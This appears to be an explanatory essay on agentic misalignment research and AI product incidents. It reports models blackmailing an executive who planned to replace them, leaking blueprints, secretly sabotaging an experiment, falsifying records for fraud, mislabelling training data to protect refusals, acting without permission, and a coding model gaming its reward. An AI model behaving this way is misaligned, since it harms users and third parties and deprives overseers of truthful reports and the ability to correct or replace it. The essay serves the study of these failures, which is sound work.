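Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an agent that reads a company's email and can send messages without approval. Its system prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests. From the emails, it learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will replace it that afternoon with a system that has the opposite goal, but nobody asks the model to threaten him.

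Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1, 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for Qwen3-235B, while Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with this prompt. In a second scenario, a competitor asks for confidential military blueprints, and the model can leak them.

These rates don't measure how often agents blackmail people in practice, because the researchers deliberately ruled out the alternatives. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. When ethical options were available, models generally preferred them. No model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's.

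A model might also blackmail Kyle because it recognises the story as fiction. Anthropic examined this by telling Claude to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. This is some evidence against that explanation, though a model's statement may not accurately reflect how it processed the scenario.

The same models normally refuse harmful requests, so their good conduct evidently did not carry over to this setting. But the setting adds tools, a strong goal, a threat and a lot of private information to an ordinary chat all at once, and the test alone can't show which of them mattered.

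### Three explanations for Claude's behaviour

In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reported Anthropic's attempt to find the cause. They considered three possibilities:

- Claude's alignment training (the training meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless) had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Training for other abilities, such as coding, had generalised badly.
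- The alignment training had a gap, so in this setting Claude fell back on habits from pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues now think Claude 4's misbehaviour was largely due to a gap in its alignment data, the vast majority of which was ordinary chat without agentic tool use. Such data had worked for models that people used mainly for chat. The coverage argument implies that this training leaves behaviour in a tool-use loop unconstrained, but it doesn't explain what the model will do there. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might, since pretraining text contains plenty of science fiction about dangerous machines.

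In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved often under the name Claude, but the difference suggests that alignment training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the habits themselves by continuing the pretraining of a base model, one with no chat training, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't written around blackmail or the other test scenarios. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not seen the stories. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

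Research outside Anthropic makes it more plausible that stories can have this effect. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on documents about invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. The documents alone did not change how the models behaved, but after further training only on duck-style science explanations, the models began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters, the behaviour not targeted by the second round of training appeared in 23 to 93% of responses, and it never appeared without the documents. A model can therefore learn a link between two traits from fiction and show no sign of it until later training strengthens one of them. These experiments involved no tools and used documents written for the purpose, so they show that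 the mechanism is possible but do not establish that it explains Claude's blackmail.

To test the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues used RL to train four versions of a small Claude model on tasks that target harmlessness. The models' conduct improved, even in the version that had received no special documents. If this kind of training encouraged misconduct, we would expect their conduct to have worsened.

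That is reasonable evidence against a fault in the harmlessness training. It is much weaker evidence about coding and other abilities, because the RL run did not include the tasks that train them. The success of the stories doesn't settle the matter either, since good stories might offset a harm from another source. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same amount of alignment training, one with tools and one without. Anthropic's experiments come close to this test, but none matches it exactly.

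### Showing the right action and explaining it

If the problem was a lack of alignment examples with agentic dilemmas, adding some should fix it. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like those in the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They had Claude respond, discarded the responses in which it misbehaved, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest. This reduced the model's average misconduct rate across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%.

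The gain was surprisingly small, given about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in nearly the right situation. Many of these responses avoided the unethical action without saying much about it. To get better ones, the researchers generated the data with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and work openly within society's rules, then removed the instruction before training. In the new responses, the model more often discussed its ethical obligations. In one, it reasoned that changing performance data would falsify records, criticised the unfair measure behind the dilemma, and proposed raising the problem through the proper channels. Training on the best set of such responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

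| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasons in these examples appeared in the visible response because the researchers had switched off Claude's separate thinking mode. Plausibly, the reasons helped because a bare refusal to sabotage a rival system teaches a model little about other situations, while an explanation of why sabotage is wrong applies to many of them. But the instruction may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment does not show that the reasons caused the whole effect. The researchers describe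 several of their findings as observations they cannot fully explain.

### Advice that transferred to tools

The most efficient training data contained no tool use. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model only has to answer. The user could usually reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight.

One such user protects a power grid from cyberattacks. A human must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, because an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. Recent attacks have moved faster than the approvals, and the user asks what the new limit should be. Claude declines to pick a number and explains why people who know the grid should decide. It then suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automatic system more authority, such as agreeing in advance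 on responses to known attacks.

Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the diagnosis, in which Claude misbehaved because its alignment data had no tools in it. The dilemmas supplied the missing tool use but barely helped unless they included good reasons, while the advice nearly eliminated the misconduct without any tool use.

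The quality of the replies mattered more than the format. Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude compare each reply with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite it to fit better. Without this final rewrite, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no added training. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%. The chat data therefore greatly improved conduct with tools only when the replies had been rewritten to fit the constitution.

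Both findings can be true if the missing tool data was one weakness among several. Claude 4's alignment training may have been too shallow to carry over to unfamiliar settings, and tool use was the one that came to matter. Adding tool examples would then help a little by making that setting familiar, but better reasons would help more because they would make the training carry over. Kutasov and colleagues draw a similar lesson when they recommend both quality and variety. It is still unclear how much of the original failure came from training in chat and how much came from the contents of those chats.

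### Tools that nobody needed

Anthropic also varied the setting without changing the users' requests. Its harmlessness training consisted mostly of chats with a short system prompt or none, in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of these chats. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the model still wasn't working as an agent.

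During RL, models trained on a mixture that included the altered chats improved faster on the misconduct tests than models trained on the original chats alone. Tool descriptions alone may help a model apply its usual standards when acting as an agent. But the researchers also changed the system prompts, and some new prompts described situations in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. Practice with these harder cases could explain part of the gain. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results, and the second description is safer.

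### A better score without a better model

Training a model on examples similar to a test can make its score less informative. The blackmail scenario was useful as a sign of a broader problem, an agent's willingness to do harm to reach a goal. If a model practises on thousands of similar scenarios, it can learn to behave well in those without behaving much better elsewhere. The airline in the rebooking example might test whether its agent lies about refunds to save money. After enough practice with refund requests, the agent could pass every time and still hide cheaper flights from customers.

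Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had received the newer kinds of training instead.

Those models differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone proves little. Kutasov and colleagues have better evidence from copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They ran a broad automated assessment on three copies, two trained on dilemmas (30 and 85 million tokens) and one trained on advice (3 million tokens). The copy trained on advice showed the least misaligned behaviour overall, even though its blackmail score was no better than that of the copy trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. Because Opus 4.5 did not train on dilemmas like the test, its score of 0%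 is more meaningful than Sonnet 4.5's similar score, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that it may not hold in situations they did not test.

### Harmless agent training that weakens refusal

Good conduct can also disappear when a developer trains a chat model to use tools. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models on ordinary web and, separately, coding tasks, using no examples meant to teach anything harmful. They then asked the models to carry out harmful tasks, such as illegal file sharing.

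A model can complete a harmful task, refuse it, or try and fail. The share of attempts that ended in neither completion nor refusal follows from the two rates that Hahm and colleagues measured, and it changes how the results look. These are the figures for harmful web tasks, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 44% → 30% |
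| GLM-4-9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 70% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 83% → 30% |

Llama lost most of its refusals. Qwen and GLM, which had rarely refused to begin with, refused slightly more often than before but completed far more harmful tasks, because they could now finish tasks they had previously failed. Most of their added danger on the web came from greater skill rather than from a loss of good conduct.

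After fine-tuning, all three models and two commercial ones refused fewer harmful coding tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%, and its completion rate rose from 50% to 78%. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell only from 40% to 37%, and its completion rate rose from 30% to 42%.

The researchers traced the change in Llama to the first few words of its output. Before fine-tuning, every refusal of a web task began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probability to words that start carrying out a task. When the researchers forced the output to begin with "I can't", Llama refused every harmful web task. It had kept the ability to refuse, much as Goedel-Prover kept its ability to call tools after training in mathematics. But the forced opening also cut success on harmless web tasks from 22% to 10%. An automatic search found better openings that restored many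 refusals while lowering ordinary performance by about 1.8%.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) links this kind of training to Anthropic's tests. Dixit fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 tool-use trajectories each, then measured how often they leaked confidential documents in the blueprint scenario.

| Fine-tuning data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
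| ToolACE, a public tool-calling collection | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Trajectories with harmful steps, after removal of those steps | 24.6% |
| Trajectories with harmful steps | 24.9% |

The harmful steps included shutting down another agent's program and using resources without permission. Removing them made no real difference to the leak rate, so the cause was spread through the rest of the trajectory. Dixit could not tell whether it was the wording of the tool calls or their order. A developer who checks training data only for harmful actions would have approved the filtered set.

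General safety benchmarks would not have shown which fine-tuned copies leaked more often, either. Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, bias, toxic language and truthfulness worsened by similar amounts for all the copies, whether they leaked in 7% of runs or in 25%.

The effect was narrow, however. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every copy, and none of them schemed in a separate set of tests. The leak rates all come from a single prompt. The trajectories contained only tool calls, with no written reasoning between them, so they showed the model what to do but not the reasons for it. Anthropic's results suggest that this omission could matter a great deal. Dixit also didn't train a copy on an equal amount of plain chat, so the experiment can't show that the tool-use format caused the harm.

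### New failures in newer models

By summer 2026, testing for blackmail was no longer the best way to find problems in Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in more than a dozen frontier models. They wrote fictional deployments and had an auditing agent play out each one 20 times per model. They found four kinds of failure: secretly sabotaging work, helping a user commit fraud, deliberately mislabelling data, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

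In the sabotage scenario, an AI company runs an experiment to which the agent has already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros, let the experiment finish and reported it as a success. It disclosed the change only after the project's leader asked direct questions. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never hid one. Several of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

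In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing startup wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to help him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In other runs, GPT-5.5 secretly warned the investors from the founder's laptop, even after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure too, because an agent that has misjudged the user's guilt can do serious and irreversible damage. Refusing further help would have been safer.

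Refusal alone is a poor measure of an agent's conduct. A model that objects to a request in chat can only decline or argue, but an agent can also act on its objection. The Claude models interfered openly, which suggests that they sometimes do this with good intentions but without permission.

The mislabelling experiment is hard to explain by tool use, because it takes place in a single exchange. The researchers gave a model the record of another model that had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the other model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no, but the prompt warned that developers would use any record labelled "no" to train future models not to refuse such orders.

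Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that the wrong label would be the one to discourage refusals, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The records had not changed, so the models were evidently choosing labels for their consequences. Stricter definitions reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Models from other developers seldom made the mistake, but the comparison isn't fair because all the records showed a Claude model defending values that Anthropic trains into Claude.

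Anthropic had used its new training methods in every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. Learning to reason about ethics may make a model more likely to act on its own moral conclusions, even when its instructions call for a plain factual answer. The follow-up doesn't test this, but researchers could do so by giving the labelling task to the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that Kutasov and colleagues trained with and without ethical reasons.

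Lynch and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank models. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version in which a given model would fail. Another problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model did.

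### How much such tests can rule out

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no case in which a deployed model had behaved as models did in its fictional dilemmas. Since then, models have harmed real people and organisations during tests. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general-release models.

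Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three earlier incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is close to what the blackmail test was designed to detect, although in this incident nobody had threatened the model or given it a goal that conflicted with its employer's.

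Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The report treats context-dependent misalignment separately, and a model that behaves well in chat but badly with certain tools would be an example. The limitations it lists include the possibility that this kind of misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

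METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had proved reliable. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

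These outside checks still depend heavily on the developer. Anthropic ran the experiments on what caused Claude's misconduct and what fixed it, using its own models and tests, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Other researchers can reuse the published scenarios, as Dixit did, but they can't retrain Claude to see whether the advice data works as described. METR's review was relatively light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

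## Product incidents that existing tests missed

In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began erasing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The faulty code had passed reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company took 15 days to fix it. Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, although most of its test results had looked good. Both incidents show how a behaviour can worsen in a product when no test covers it. Neither shows that one-shot training leaves a model unprepared for tool use, because the first fault lay in the software around the model and the second appeared in ordinary chat.

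### A coding agent that lost its reasons

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, three separate changes had made Claude Code worse:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Loss of earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
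| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

These were changes to the harness, its settings and the system prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that the model's weights stayed the same, so training did not cause the decline. Anthropic's tests did detect the effect of the first change. They showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but the company misjudged whether its users would prefer quality or speed.

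Anthropic intended the second change to reduce the computation needed to resume idle sessions. The provider normally stores its computations for the earlier part of a prompt so that the next request doesn't have to repeat them. After a period of inactivity, it deletes them, and the next request has to process the whole history. Anthropic wanted to shorten that one request by leaving out the model's old reasoning, then go back to sending the reasoning in full. Instead, the bug caused the removal to continue for the rest of the session.

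Suppose a programmer comes back from a long lunch and asks Claude Code to speed up a slow web page:

1. The model reads the code and reasons that it must not change a certain function, because the billing system depends on it.
2. On the next request, the harness keeps this reasoning, since it is the most recent. The model now reasons about a database query and edits it.
3. On the request after that, the harness keeps only the reasoning about the query. The context still contains the programmer's message, the tool calls and their results, but the warning about the billing system has gone.
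4. The page is still slow, so the model changes the function.

Nothing in this sequence stops the loop, because at each step the model can produce another plausible tool call from the readable history it receives, and the harness runs it. If the programmer sends another message while the model is using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current work disappears. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. These symptoms are unsurprising, since MiniMax had measured a large drop in τ²-bench scores when its harness discarded earlier reasoning.

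The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's history management, the interface it uses to send requests to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. A test that runs a task from start to finish without a break would never trigger it. Staff often used different builds from the public one, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version.

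A situation that is rare in a test suite can be routine for some users. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

User complaints led Anthropic to the faults. The company began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Engineers eventually found the faults using specific examples they could reproduce.

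According to InfoQ, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's explanation does not confirm everything in the audit. But a developer can easily calculate from an agent's logs how often it reads relevant code before editing it, which a grader that looks only at the finished program would miss.

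### Twenty-five words between tool calls

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

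A 3% drop on one test is easy to overlook, since Liu and colleagues found that BFCL's multi-turn scores can vary by up to about that much between runs of the same model. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models, though Anthropic does not name the test or give the number of runs. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the effect might be smaller in a different prompt.

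The limit may have hurt because a model can use the text between tool calls to state a plan, compare a result with what it expected, or record why it rejected an option. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's long outputs help it with hard problems. A single exchange has no text between tool calls, so one-shot tests could not have measured the effect of this part of the instruction.

### When complaints have many small causes

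Investigating complaints about an agent does not always reveal a large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints in autumn 2025. Neither the team's own use of the agent nor its main product statistics had shown a decline. The team moved all OpenAI staff to the public set-up, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), and tested the agent across software versions and types of hardware.

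The team found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which could cause trouble if the second attempt also failed. Another bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, could make the model switch languages mid-sentence.

The most relevant finding was that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. In a compaction, the harness replaces a long history with a summary. A growing share of sessions used this feature, so users could have had worse results even if the model and harness had stayed the same, because they were working in longer or more complex sessions. A test made of short tasks would show no change.

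### An update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

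OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. After supervised fine-tuning, it uses RL with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users can also prefer a reply because it agrees with them.

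The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A simplified reward shows how this can happen:

$$R=(1-w)\,R_{\text{main}}+w\,R_{\text{approval}}$$

Here $R_{\text{main}}$ is the main signal, $R_{\text{approval}}$ is a score for how much users like the reply, and $w$ is the weight of that approval. In an invented example, a user describes a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If one change raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2, the candid reply still has the higher reward, 0.64 against 0.58. If a second change adds another 0.2, the flattering reply has the higher reward, 0.66 against 0.58. Each change would therefore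 pass a test for flattery on its own, but the two together would fail it.

OpenAI had no such test in its launch process. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not use them to decide on releases. Its offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. Its A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare its results with the old version's, also looked good.

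The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If training teaches a model to win approval through flattery, the flattery will also raise its score on a test that measures approval. The good A/B results were therefore weak evidence that the reward had worked as intended.

Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B tests had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considers that decision the biggest mistake of the incident. The testers turned out to be right, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that prove harmless.

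This failure occurred in chat and did not depend on tool use. It is relevant because OpenAI measured whether users liked the model but not whether the model flattered them.

### Broken tool calls in Cursor's agent

A third incident did involve tool use, and it came from training on live agent sessions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model partly on real users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns these responses into rewards and can release a new checkpoint about every five hours. It also describes two ways Composer had learned to avoid bad rewards.

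When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never received a negative reward. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, other outputs must become more likely. These can include invalid calls, even if training never rewards them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

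The second problem resembled premature termination. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never encouraged the model to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

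Cursor runs every checkpoint through its test suites and releases it only if the results are good. This suggests that the affected checkpoints passed, but Jackson and colleagues do not confirm this or report how often either behaviour occurred. One of Cursor's quality measures is how often the agent's edits remain in the user's code. If Cursor calculates this only from edits that the agent makes, an agent could improve its score by avoiding difficult edits.

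Composer was trained with real tools, tasks and users, but it still learned bad habits because of a flaw in the reward. This is evidence that training under real conditions is not enough to prevent such failures.

Feedback on individual steps might help with such problems. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes how Cursor trained a later version. When the model makes a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a short hint at that point. It then trains the model towards the output probabilities it has with the hint, so the correction applies to the step that went wrong. Someone still has to identify the mistake.

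### What developers' accounts can establish

The evidence about causes is strongest for Claude Code, because Anthropic found a defect in the code and measured the effect of one line of a prompt by removing it. OpenAI was less certain about GPT-4o. It wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and did not publish an experiment that removed them one at a time.

These accounts show that testing had a blind spot that mattered to users, but they don't show how common such cases are. Companies are more likely to explain a fault publicly after many people have complained, and a fault that nobody notices is never reported. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that people can correct an agent whose performance is declining if they are watching it, but in an automated process the damage may stay hidden until several tasks later. Published incidents may therefore under-represent agents that work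 unsupervised.

The accounts also don't measure how much one-shot training contributed. Claude Code got worse without any new training, GPT-4o failed in chat, and Composer learned its faults from multi-step sessions. A bug or a badly designed reward can make an agent forget its plan or stop too early, which may look like the result of too little multi-turn training.

### Wider tests and better reviews

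Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to measure the effect of individual lines. This is a good remedy for the 25-word limit, since a broader set of tests exposed that problem. The tests would not have caught the reasoning bug unless someone had thought to include a long pause.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If a change has no effect and a developer runs 100 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is $1-0.95^{100}$, or over 99%. The developer then has to repeat runs to find out which drops are real. Small drops also take many tasks to detect. Distinguishing a success rate of 67% from one of 70% by two standard errors takes about 1,900 separate tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number, but long agent tasks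 are expensive to run.

Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Those employees would then run the same software as customers, but engineers at an AI company may still use it differently.

Automated code review may help catch bugs like the one that erased reasoning. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty code and the other repositories needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew where the bug was, and it did not report how many false alarms the tool raises on ordinary code. It also did not release Opus 4.7 until three weeks after the bug.

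Review has since become more important. By October 2026, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and the team said nobody had a complete mental model of the program. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Repeated review of the same code is of limited use against a bug that spans several systems if the reviewer can see only one of them, so Anthropic's decision to give the review tool more repositories seems more promising.

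### Gradual release

Anthropic plans to release risky changes gradually and to add soak periods, during which a change runs for some time before wider release. This limits how many people a fault can affect and allows time to find problems that appear only after an idle hour or in a long session.

Whether a gradual release reveals a problem depends on what the developer measures. OpenAI first gave the flattering version of GPT-4o to a small group, saw encouraging results and went ahead with the release. Running several gradual releases at once can also make it hard to tell which change caused a problem, as happened with Claude Code's three overlapping changes. Developers can reduce this difficulty by recording which changes each user has received and keeping a comparison group that receives none of them.

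Very frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose the share of responses in which an agent edits code falls by 0.5 percentage points with each new checkpoint. Each drop is too small to block a release, but after 20 checkpoints, or about four days at Cursor's fastest pace, the share has fallen by 10 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with the previous version, would make this drift easier to see.

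### Behaviour checks that can block a launch

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI began adding flattery tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Before that, it had used hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, while the safety tests that could stop a launch focused on harm by malicious users.

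In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as less "lazy" than its predecessors. But it was sometimes dishonest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

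These faults matter much more in an agent than in a chat model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. A test that counted only finished tasks could have favoured the withheld version. Kovalenko and Redchych's small shopping agents showed a similar conflict between BFCL scores and asking for confirmation.

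The cancellation shows that a behaviour check can stop a launch even when the model has improved in another respect. But a company under commercial pressure can lower the standard or overrule the result. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. If, before training a model, developers published their tests and the scores that would block its release, outsiders could at least check whether the developers had kept to them.
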